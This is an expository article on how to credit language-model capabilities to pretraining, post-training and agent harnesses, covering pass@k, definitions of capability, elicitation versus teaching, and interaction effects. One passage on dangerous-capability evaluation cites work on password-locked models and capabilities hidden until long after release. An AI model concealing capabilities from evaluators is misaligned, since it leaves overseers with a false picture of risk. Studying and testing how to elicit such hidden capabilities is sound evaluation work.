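# Attributing capabilities across base, instruction-tuned and agentic language models

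## Base models, instruction-tuned models and agents

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given any stretch of text. People use these networks in three forms. A *base model* is the network after pretraining, when it can predict the next token across a huge range of text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. An *instruction-tuned model* is the same network after further training on example answers, human preferences or both, which makes it respond to requests. All training after pretraining is called *post-training*. An *agent* is a model together with a *harness* (many papers say "scaffold"), the software that builds the model's input, carries out the actions it proposes, returns the results and determines when to stop. When one of these systems succeeds at a task, pretraining, post-training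 and the harness may each have contributed, so attributing the success requires knowing what each of them does.

### One request, three systems

Take a programmer whose code repository has one failing test, and who types "fix this failing test".

For a base model, that line is the opening of a document, and the model continues it. The next line could be another item on a to-do list, or the rest of a forum post by someone stuck on the same problem. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned version of the base model GPT-3, includes a well-known example. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 produced four more requests of the same sort, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. That is quite a good guess about how a page of such prompts continues. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment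 research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task the user wants to perform".

So a base model's failure on the bare request is weak evidence that the network can't repair the code. The programmer can instead paste in the faulty function and the error message, then add the heading "Corrected version", which makes a corrected function a likely continuation. *Few-shot prompting* is a systematic way of changing the document like this. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, defines it as giving the model a few worked examples of a task and then one unsolved case, with no change to the weights. Its experiments typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. One-shot prompting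 gives a single example, and zero-shot prompting gives only an instruction. Brown and colleagues chose these terms to stay neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in pretraining, a question that bears on where to credit the capability.

A base model also won't necessarily stop once it has finished the function. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code, and had to cut off its output whenever it began a new function, class or comment, because otherwise it kept writing code.

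Instruction tuning changes the weights so that an answer becomes the likely continuation of a request. It usually changes the input as well, through a *chat template*, a fixed layout that marks where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. The marks are often special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for this purpose. The programmer's line is now formatted as a user message, followed by a marker that opens the model's turn. The model then writes a reply and an end marker. Nothing runs the test before the model replies. If the message includes the code, the reply will probably be a patch; otherwise, a sensible reply asks to see the code.

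The special tokens in a chat template can have a large effect on a model's benchmark score. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with all its training data and intermediate checkpoints. It reports short trial runs that added chat-style data to the later part of base-model training. The model scored 49.43 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, when the data had no template, 0 when it had a template with special tokens, and 46.02 when the template's markers were written as ordinary text. The model trained with special tokens had started to emit them in its answers, and most of the loss came from the scoring program failing to parse those answers. The score of 0 therefore does not show that the model had forgotten arithmetic.

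The agent can run the failing test. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, describes an agent as a model and a harness, and divides the harness into six parts. On the failing test, these parts would work roughly as follows. A context manager assembles the input from the request, descriptions of the tools and perhaps a list of files. The model writes a command that runs the test, and the action interface executes it in a shell. The observation interface turns the output, possibly thousands of lines of log, into text that the model can process. A state store keeps the history, the edited files and any notes, and serves as the system's memory because the model's weights stay fixed during the run. The control loop calls the model again, schedules retries and applies the stopping rule. A verification and governance layer runs checks,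 restricts what commands may touch and can undo an edit.

This lets a model that needs three tries make all three, using the error message from each failed try to guide the next, but it doesn't make the model better at reading code.

The cycle of proposed action, execution and returned result is the *action loop*, and the full record of one run is a *trajectory*. Ordinary harnesses are built for instruction-tuned models. They rely on chat templates and prescribed formats for tool calls, so a base model often produces malformed output in them. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by formatting each run as a document. Under a heading for thinking, the base model writes a sentence or two and then a shell command between tags. In the paper's illustration, the model searches for the relevant source files and then prints the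 test file. The harness stops the model at the closing tag, runs the command, pastes the output below as an observation and lets the model continue. A run ends when the model writes a submission tag, reaches 30 steps, or goes back to repeating the same action after one hint to try something else. A harness can therefore work with a base model directly, although in this case the model had help from an instruction-tuned model, which wrote the first three steps of each run.

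### The stages of training

Olmo 3 is a useful example of the order of training because its developers documented every stage. Pretraining came first and used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, code, scientific PDFs and similar material. The same kind of training then continued on selected data, a stage most developers now call *midtraining*. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens weighted towards maths, code and question answering. Training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, extended the length of text the model can handle from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens.

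Post-training starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example outputs. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, these included long written chains of thought. Preference training follows. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had people rank several outputs for the same prompt, trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers and needs no reward model. The next stage is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which the model attempts a problem, an automatic check decides whether the answer is correct, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. For code, the check can be a test suite.

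In the newest stage, the model acts in a loop during training. Each attempt is a whole trajectory of commands, outputs and corrections, and the reward depends on how the run ends. Guo and colleagues describe planning, tool use, checking and error recovery as behaviours that developers increasingly train into the weights this way. A habit that a harness once had to enforce, such as rerunning the test after every edit, may then come from the model.

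The order of training stages varies between models. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Llama 3.1's developers extended its context before midtraining, Qwen 3's did so after midtraining, and GLM 4.5's did so after SFT. Ettinger and colleagues also released a variant of their own model that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

In 2022, OpenAI suggested that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting, rather than teaching much that was new. Its reason was that the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Labellers did prefer the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which shows how much users value readiness to answer. But the 2% argument about where abilities come from depends on the training budget, and budgets have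 changed. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days that went into the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3. Calendar time is a rough proxy for compute, and those days include repeated runs to tune settings, but the 2% figure clearly can't be applied to newer models without checking.

### Where the base model ends

Many recent base models have been trained on more than ordinary text, despite what the word "base" suggests. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining. When they compared two mixes of equal size, the one with this material did better on every group of base-model tests (48.7 against 43.1 on maths, for example). *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a midtraining recipe from NVIDIA in which agent trajectories make up 10% of the tokens. The recipe uses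 over a million trajectories from more than ten harnesses, all formatted in the finished model's chat template. The paper lists Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 as other coding models with a midtraining stage of agentic, long-context data. For *IQuest-Q1* (2026), developers ran an agent on purpose-built tasks and kept its valid, complete trajectories for midtraining.

The mathematics doesn't supply a border either. *TrajLong* (2026), which concerns midtraining on trajectories, gives the quantity to minimise as

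L = −[ Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ] / Σ mₜ

where xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gives it, and mₜ is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 if it serves only as context. Set every mₜ to 1 and this is plain next-token training. Set it to 1 only on the model's own words and tool calls, and the result is standard SFT. Singhal and colleagues mask their midtraining trajectories in just this second way. What separates their midtraining from SFT is the mixture of data, its amount and its place in the schedule.

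The names of training stages vary between research groups. In the NVIDIA paper, "base model" means the checkpoint before midtraining, while Olmo 3 Base is the checkpoint after midtraining and the long-context stage. Qin and colleagues trained a model in five stages, with instruction data starting in the second and trajectories starting in the third, and call all five pretraining. In an older example, Chen and colleagues called Codex's 100 billion tokens of extra training on code "fine-tuning", but a similar stage would probably count as midtraining today. The same set of trajectories can therefore count as part of base training or post-training, and a comparison of "base" with "post-trained" models will attribute its effects accordingly. If a 2026 base model repairs the failing test in a loop like the one above, the label "base" doesn't show whether the model is drawing on what people wrote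 about code or on thousands of recorded runs in which another agent repaired failing tests.

### Counting successes: pass@k

Even for a specific checkpoint, "can it fix the test?" has no single answer, because models usually generate text by random sampling and one attempt may fail where the next succeeds. Researchers therefore report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds, with pass@1 being ordinary accuracy.

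Measuring pass@16 by making exactly 16 attempts per problem gives noisy results. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number n of attempts, count the c that succeed, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all failures. (If fewer than k attempts failed, the fraction is zero and pass@k is 1.)

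Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at the failing test and 2 succeed. Pass@1 is 2/64, or 3.1%. For pass@16, a random draw of 16 attempts contains no success only if both successes are among the 48 left out, which has probability (48/64) × (47/63), or about 56.0%. Pass@16 is therefore 44.0%. Using 2/64 as p in the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 39.8%, but Chen and colleagues show that this formula is biased, and on average its estimate is too low.

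The same model thus scores 3.1% or 44.0% depending on k. Which figure matters depends on whether there is a way to identify a correct attempt. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is equivalent to letting an oracle that knows the tests in advance choose the attempt. On HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written Python problems, a version of Codex tuned on correct standalone functions solved 37.7% with a single attempt. With 100 attempts and the tests to select among them, it solved 77.5%. When they instead selected the attempt to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%.

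Our programmer can check each patch by running the failing test. A harness that retries until the test passes can turn much of the model's pass@k into delivered results without new training, although a patch can pass that test and still be wrong. Many tasks, such as writing a legal brief, have no such check.

### Who gets the credit

If a new release of a coding agent fixes twice as many failing tests as the last one, the developers may have changed the pretraining data, the reinforcement learning, the retry rule or all three. The score alone doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

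A team that credits reinforcement learning with a gain that came from midtraining will spend its next training budget in the wrong place. To avoid this mistake, Singhal and colleagues gave the midtrained and original checkpoints identical SFT before comparing them. Buyers and researchers can also misattribute gains when they compare models. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a redesigned interface substantially improved a fixed model's results, so a ranking of agents may partly reflect differences in their harnesses.

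The stakes are probably highest for evaluators judging the risk of a model whose weights are about to become public. After release, the developer no longer controls the harness, the number of attempts or any further training. An evaluator who sees a score of 3.1% on a dangerous task has to consider whether an outsider with a good checker could reach 44.0%, and whether a little more training would make the rare success routine. Instruction tuning can change the risk even where it adds no knowledge. OpenAI warned in 2022 that models trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse because they do what people tell them.

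## What it means to credit a capability to one layer

Before crediting pretraining with a model's ability to repair code, one has to decide what it means for a model to have an ability it often fails to show. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts the "conditional analysis" from the philosophy of human action, which holds that people can do what they would do if they tried. On this view, a sleeping pianist can still play the piano. In the version for machine learning, a model has a capability to do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

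### Trying, for a language model

Crediting a capability to a model requires deciding what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify it with the function the network computes, which maps a list of tokens to a score for each possible next token. They treat the prompt, the sampling method, content filters and software that executes the output as background conditions. On this view, post-training produces a new model, while a harness only changes the conditions in which the same model works. But they regard the boundary as largely a convention. Whatever evaluators hold fixed in every evaluation can count as part of the model, and very elaborate software around a network may amount to a new model. A company that sells a coding agent only as a package could therefore credit the package with a capability that the weights alone lack, without making a factual mistake.

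A simpler account would require only that the model reliably gets the right answer under some set of conditions, not that it tries to. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners use this account, but they reject it because a right answer can be a coincidence. If a prompt tells a chat model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the reply is correct but has nothing to do with addition. They also cite BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from its premises, largely through shortcuts such as word overlap. Its performance fell on examples designed so that those shortcuts failed. Another of their cases is GPT-4, which had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs.

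So they add a condition. A model is able to do X if, in some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across the test questions whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of that output. The clause about explanation stands in for "trying" and requires no claim about what the model wants. In practice, they test whether the output changes when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and whether it stays the same when the change is irrelevant. If the question is 23 + 34, a model that is adding will answer 58 when 23 becomes 24, and will still answer 57 when the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus". A model that is obeying an instruction to output 57 fails the first part of the test because it answers 57 even when 23 becomes 24.

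An output can pass both parts and still be wrong, because an attempt can fail. Under Harding and Sharadin's protocol, an evaluator asks a model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that aren't attempts, and checks how often the rest succeed. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to credit the model with the capability.

Base models are a good test of this account because they have no settled task until a prompt supplies one. Suppose a programmer pastes in a faulty function and adds "fix this failing test", and the base model continues with a post from another forum user who has the same problem. If the post would be the same kind of complaint whatever the bug was, it isn't an attempt at a repair, so the evaluator discards it instead of counting it as a failure. When the heading "Corrected version" is added to the prompt, the same model writes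 a patch that changes with the bug. These outputs count as attempts, and if enough of them pass the test, the base model was already able to repair the code when it was given the first prompt.

The second part of the test gives the wrong result here if applied literally. Renaming a variable is irrelevant to the repair, but a good patch will contain the new name, so one has to compare what the patches do rather than their wording. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a similar problem with translation, where practically any change to the input is relevant.

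The account also suggests a way to divide credit. Leaving coincidental successes aside,

P(success) = P(try) × P(success | try)

A base model that attempts a repair on 2% of bare requests and succeeds in 60% of those attempts would score 1.2%. If instruction tuning raised the attempt rate to 95% and left the success rate at 60%, the score would rise to 57% entirely because the model tries more often. Harding and Sharadin use this distinction between trying and succeeding to interpret several techniques. Few-shot examples get a model to try the intended task, whereas a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, changes what a model tries but leaves most underlying abilities unchanged, because it updates the weights little compared with earlier training, penalises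 large departures from the original model, and can be reversed by further fine-tuning or a suitable prompt. That argument was reasonable in 2024 for training on preferences, but it gives no reason to think that a long run of RLVR leaves the success rate per attempt unchanged.

The two 60% figures could also mislead, because the few requests that a base model attempts may be the easy ones. Harding and Sharadin advise caution whenever a model tries to answer only a narrow range of questions.

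Sometimes a model's output is consistent with two different aims. Codex wrote worse code when solutions with subtle bugs preceded the task than when correct ones did, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The output depended on both the task description and the quality of the earlier code, which is irrelevant to solving the task but helps a lot in predicting how the file continues. The result can be described as a poor attempt at correct code or a good attempt at matching the earlier code, and the behavioural test doesn't show which description is right.

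Harding and Sharadin raise a harder case themselves. Suppose training against hate speech worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try producing it. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, although most people would say the model had lost the ability. Drawing on the literature on human ability, they suggest requiring that some action leading to X be practically available. An action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. This makes the definition depend on probability and raises the question of how much is enough.

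### Capability as a range of inputs or as a circuit

Another conception defines capability without reference to trying: a model, treated as a function f, has a capability over a set of inputs A if f approximates a target function g, such as addition, on A. "It can add" then becomes something like "it can add integers below a thousand when the question has this format". Our base model lacks the repair capability over bare requests but may have it over documents with a "Corrected version" heading, and instruction tuning extends the set of inputs over which the model has the capability. This is clearer than saying that pretraining or post-training supplied the capability. But evaluators have to choose A, and two who choose differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same checkpoint without either being wrong. A benchmark also tests only a sample of A, so any claim about the rest is an inference.

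*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) takes a similar approach for developers who want to know what training data to add. It defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of test items with similar conditions. A single failed item is therefore only an observation, because the cause may be ambiguous wording, an unlucky sample or a fault in the program that parses the answer.

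A third conception equates a capability with a *circuit*, a part of the network that carries out a particular computation. On this view, a model can add if it contains a circuit that adds, whether or not that circuit is active on a given prompt. Attribution would then be fairly direct. If the circuit for locating bugs is already in the base checkpoint, pretraining built it, and later training at most changed when it runs. This view is attractive for safety work because light fine-tuning might bring an unused circuit into use. But it is hard to isolate the circuit for anything as broad as repairing code. The view also leaves out the harness, which is needed to execute any command the network writes.

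The conceptions can lead to different conclusions from the same facts. Suppose the base model has a working repair circuit but responds to the bare request with a to-do list. It has the capability on the circuit view but lacks it over the set of bare requests. On the conditional analysis, the answer depends on whether some other prompt reliably gets the model to attempt the repair.

Capabilities can also be defined, using methods from psychology, as the hidden factors that best explain why some models score higher than others. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three such factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Such factors describe differences across a population of models, but they don't show which stage of training put one model ahead of another.

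### Eliciting and teaching

Whichever conception one adopts, it must limit what an evaluator may do to a model when testing what it can do. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it writes any particular 20-token patch with probability 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Because that probability isn't zero, the program can repair the code, or do any other task, if it has unlimited attempts. Unlimited training raises the same problem, because a network with random weights becomes a competent programmer with enough training.

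If no sampling, prompting or training counts as elicitation, a model can be said to lack a capability just because its prompt was badly worded. By that rule, the Olmo 3 trial model that scored 0 on GSM8K couldn't do grade-school maths, even though the main problem was how the scoring program parsed its answers. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have particular reason to avoid this error. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* starts from the observation that simple prompts often fail to bring out everything a model can do. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) add that people have found hidden capabilities in models long after release.

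One proposed limit is a sampling budget. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with finite sampling, search and training. Training that makes those behaviours more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. They start from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model, in which the best achievable distribution is

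q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

where p₀(y|x) is the base model's probability of response y to prompt x, R is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The correct patch has a base probability of 0.1% and a reward of 1, and the wrong patch has a base probability of 99.9% and a reward of 0. The formula gives the correct patch a probability of 12.9% at β = 0.2 and 95.7% at β = 0.1. The second result would show up as a large gain on a benchmark, even though the base model already produced the correct patch once in a thousand attempts. No reward can raise the probability of a response whose base probability p₀ is exactly zero.

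Li and Liu sort behaviours by how readily the base model produces them. Some lie in "basins", where ordinary sampling produces them steadily. Others lie in "tails" and appear only after many attempts, so it is easy to mistake training that amplifies them for training that creates them. A third group sits behind "barriers", because reaching them takes a series of unlikely steps. To cross a barrier, training has to change how the model generates trajectories, for instance through search, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that bring in new information. The remaining behaviours are those the base model can't produce at all.

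Li and Liu argue that the name of the training method doesn't determine whether training adds new behaviour or reweights what the base model could already do. SFT on solutions from a stronger model can introduce behaviour that the base model would never have produced, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty may only reweight existing behaviour. This seems right, and it contradicts the common habit of equating SFT with imitation and reinforcement learning with discovery. But theirs is a position paper without experiments, and they say that the size of accessible support depends on the base model, the sampling method, the way success is judged and the compute available. Two researchers with different compute budgets can therefore classify the same gain differently.

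Reliability is a stricter test than whether a model can ever produce a behaviour. A model that repairs code once in a thousand attempts has that behaviour in the tail of its output distribution, but it can hardly repair code in the ordinary sense. Some studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) set numerical thresholds for when a problem counts as solvable. Harding and Sharadin argue that the required success rate should vary with the capability, because even one success may be cause for concern if the behaviour is harmful.

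Others limit the amount of training. In Harding and Sharadin's view, if a model succeeds after very little fine-tuning compute, that is indirect evidence that the original model could already do the task, and the compute required could serve as a measure of how hard the capability is to elicit. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. But compute and parameter counts are indirect measures of how much the model learned from the training data, which is what matters.

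Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure that directly. Just before the model trains on each example, one records how many bits it would take to encode the correct answer using the model's current predictions. An answer the model expects costs almost nothing, and a surprising one costs a lot. One then adds up these costs over the n examples and subtracts what n fresh examples would cost with the finished model:

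EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test

EDL stands for excess description length, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and L_test is the finished model's average loss per held-out example. EDL estimates how much generally useful information the weights have absorbed.

EDL can separate eliciting from teaching when scores can't. In an invented example, two models start at 10 bits per answer and reach 1 bit after 100 examples. The first drops to 1 bit after a single example, so its total is 10 + 99 = 109 bits and its EDL is 9. The second improves in a straight line, for a total of 550 bits and an EDL of 450. Their performance before and after training is identical, but the first model probably only had to learn which of its existing skills the task required. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One worked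 example may be enough to show which kind of answer to give.

When training teaches a capability, by contrast, EDL per example may rise for a while as the model assembles the pieces it needs. Learning an output format also produces a quick early gain, which can obscure the pattern, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer.

They also preview experiments from a companion paper. When they shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should when there is nothing general to learn. When they first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, the information it needed for the target task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to several model families and kinds of task, also finds that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level of performance.

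This is probably the most promising of the proposed limits, but it has gaps. EDL depends on the training algorithm, and the theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning. A low value also doesn't prove that a capability was latent. If a model lacks only one fact that a task requires, such as a function's new name, teaching that fact also takes few bits.

The experiment with the related skill complicates attribution because it implies that whether SFT elicits or teaches a capability depends on what earlier stages covered. If a developer moves agent trajectories from SFT into midtraining, the later SFT will look more like elicitation, even if the finished model is much the same.

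Prompts can supply information too. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, an instruction-tuned model wrote the first three steps of each base-model run. If those steps had already located the bug, part of the credit would belong to the instruction-tuned model.

### Which layer to subtract first

Even with an agreed line between eliciting and teaching, credit depends on the order in which one adds or removes the layers. Take these invented scores, in percent of tasks solved:

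| | Poor harness | Good harness |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 5 | 30 |
| Post-trained weights | 40 | 75 |

Training the model and improving the harness together raise the score by 70 points, from 5 to 75. A developer who trains first gains 35 points, from 5 to 40, and then another 35 from the harness. A developer who improves the harness first gains 25 points, from 5 to 30, and then 45 from training. So training accounts for 35 or 45 points and the harness for 35 or 25, depending on which came first, even though the starting and final scores are the same.

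The 10-point discrepancy is the *interaction effect*, the part of a result that depends on the combination and that one can't assign to either factor alone:

75 − 40 − 30 + 5 = 10

If the improvements simply added up, the best system would score 65. It scores 75, perhaps because the good harness returns clear error messages that only the post-trained model makes much use of.

Researchers often report ablations, in which they remove one component at a time from a finished system. Here, removing the post-training lowers the score by 45 points and removing the good harness lowers it by 35, so the two components appear to account for 80 points of a 70-point gain. If researchers instead add one component at a time to the weakest system, the contributions are 35 and 25, which sum to 60 and leave 10 points of the gain unexplained.

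The *Shapley average*, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work, avoids this mismatch. It averages each component's contribution over every order in which the components can be added. Training gets (35 + 45)/2 = 40 points and the harness gets (25 + 35)/2 = 30, which add up to 70. The rule splits the interaction effect equally between the two.

The equal split is a reasonable convention rather than a causal finding. No change in the table raises the score by 40 or 30 points. The shares also depend on how we count the components. Suppose we count SFT and reinforcement learning separately, and the 10 interaction points appear only when both are combined with the good harness. The harness's share of those points then falls from 5 to 3.3, although every system scores the same as before.

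Even the sign of the interaction depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or log-odds. The good harness multiplies the base weights' odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 8.1, and post-training multiplies them by about 12.7. If these effects combined independently, the best system would score about 84. It scores 75, so the interaction is negative in log-odds, although it was positive in percentage points.

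If the tests were fair, the four scores can support narrower causal claims. With the good harness, replacing the base weights with the post-trained ones adds 45 points. A team that already has the harness can use that figure to decide whether to pay for training. An evaluator who wants to know what outsiders could do with the released post-trained weights needs the score of 75 and can ignore the shares. Experiments that cross many models with many harnesses often split the variance in scores instead, which also leaves an interaction term.

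The score of 30 for base weights in a good harness is especially doubtful, because a harness built around a chat template could push such a score near zero for reasons that have little to do with solving the task. Counting the harness first would then give it too little credit and training too much, while counting training first would leave the shares unchanged, because that calculation doesn't involve this score.

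### Reliability over many steps

Agent tasks can produce large interaction effects simply because success probabilities multiply across steps. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A model that is 95% reliable per step finishes 7.7% of 50-step tasks, while one that is 99% reliable finishes 60.5%. An improvement of four percentage points on a single-step test becomes a nearly eightfold improvement on the long task. A small gain from training can therefore look like a new capability once the model runs as an agent.

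A harness can have an even larger effect. Suppose it detects every failed step and allows one retry, which succeeds at the same rate. At 95% reliability per attempt, both attempts fail 0.25% of the time, so the system finishes 88.2% of the 50-step tasks. At 99% reliability with the retry, it finishes 99.5%. Training adds 52.8 points without the retry but only 11.3 with it, because training and the retry prevent many of the same failures. The estimated effect of training therefore depends on whether the tested agent can retry.

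In real runs, the success rate is usually higher than pⁿ because agents can undo some mistakes and failures tend to cluster on the same difficult tasks.

Compounding also complicates Li and Liu's distinction between elicitation and creation. At 80% reliability per step, a model finishes a 50-step task about once in 70,000 attempts, too rarely for most sampling budgets. At 95%, it has about a 72% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Training that raises reliability from 80% to 95% therefore creates a capability if judged by the whole trajectory, but if judged by individual steps, it makes the model more consistent at things it already did four times out of five.

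## The same tasks given to base and instruction-tuned models

The most direct way to find out what instruction tuning adds is to give a base model and its tuned version the same tasks and compare their scores. Both start from the same pretraining, so any difference should come from later training. But one prompt rarely suits both models. The tuned model can answer a bare question, but the base model may continue it with more questions, as GPT-3 did with the moon landing. Adding a page of solved examples helps the base model, but the resulting prompt may be unlike anything in the tuned model's later training. Researchers therefore have to choose between giving both models identical input and giving each one input it can use, a problem called *prompt parity*. This choice can change a score as much as the tuning does.

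### From preferred answers to correct ones

Early evidence was mostly about people's preferences. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the much larger GPT-3, but this may have been because its answers addressed the request or stopped at a sensible length. The InstructGPT paper also reported that training on human preferences lowered scores on some public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, and that mixing pretraining text back in made the drop smaller.

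Zhou and colleagues made LIMA (2023) by training a 65-billion-parameter Llama base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. People often liked its answers as much as those of far more heavily tuned models. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use. But their main evidence was again which answers people preferred. Such preferences are sensitive to style and could easily fail to show that the 1,000 examples hadn't taught the model some ability.

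URIAL (2023), a prompting method from Lin and colleagues, requires no further training of the base model. It puts a general instruction and as few as three fixed example exchanges before the user's question. When a language model scored the answers, base models prompted this way came close to tuned versions of the same models and sometimes beat them.

Later work has used tasks with correct answers, and the results narrow these claims. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports an experiment similar to URIAL on Google's Gemma-2-9B. Three worked examples raised the base model's accuracy by 20 to 54 percentage points, which closed much of the gap with the tuned version. But at most 22% of the base model's answers had the numbered steps that the study needed. This combination of higher accuracy and mostly missing format is roughly what LIMA's hypothesis would predict.

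### What counts as the same prompt

The strictest way to compare base and instruction-tuned models is to give them all identical text. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) did this with 41 open-weight models, which had to complete passages about characters with false beliefs. This could be unfair to tuned models, which were later trained to answer questions, so a follow-up in the same paper presented the passages to 21 of the models as questions, using each model's own chat template.

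Putting both models in the chat template may not work. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish in the template because it couldn't interpret the special tokens. The paper therefore gave the base model plain text, kept the template for the tuned model, and counted how often certain words appeared in replies to introspective questions. "Philosophy" appeared in 34% of the tuned model's replies and in fewer than 9% of the base model's, which is below the noise level. The paper notes that this difference combines the effects of post-training and the template.

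A chat template can also change the size of a difference between base and tuned models without changing its direction. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) compares how closely Qwen2.5 models agree with a reference ranking of answers. The tuned model agreed more than the base model at every size, with plain prompts and the chat template, but the template greatly enlarged the preference margins of the tuned 3B and 7B models.

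Where both formats work at all, it makes sense to run both models in both and publish all four scores. The search for good prompts also needs to be equally thorough for each model. If a researcher tries twenty wordings on the tuned model and one on the base model, the difference in scores will partly reflect the extra effort spent on the tuned model's prompts.

### Worked examples in place of tuning

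In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) deliberately gave base and instruction-tuned models different prompts. They did the tuning themselves, so they knew what the tuning data contained. They trained 90 models across all their experiments, starting from Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B. The standard tuning set had 20,000 examples from 37 existing language tasks, rewritten as instructions. At test time, the tuned model got each question without examples, while the base model got worked examples from that task's training set. The base model without examples served as a control.

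These are some of the scores for Llama-2 13B, averaged over three runs:

| Task | Guessing | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| SocialIQA (social common sense) | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| GSM8K (multiple-choice version) | 25 | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

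Without examples, the base model scored 0.7 on GSM8K, far below chance, so it mostly wasn't choosing an option. With examples, it outscored the tuned model. Neither model could track the shuffled objects.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation between the base and instruction-tuned models' scores across tasks. For Llama-2 13B, the published averages on all 21 tasks give a Spearman rank correlation of about 0.68, where 1 would mean the tasks rank in the same order for both models. Without SNLI and the two versions of MNLI, a similar inference test, the correlation rises to about 0.91. The tuning data included the training sets of these tests, which probably explains why the tuned model did so much better on them.

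Some of this correlation comes from the tests themselves. Guessing scores 50 on a yes-or-no task and 14 on the tracking task, and BLEU, the measure used for translation, produced low scores for every model in the study. The scores of two models with nothing in common would also tend to put such tasks in a similar order.

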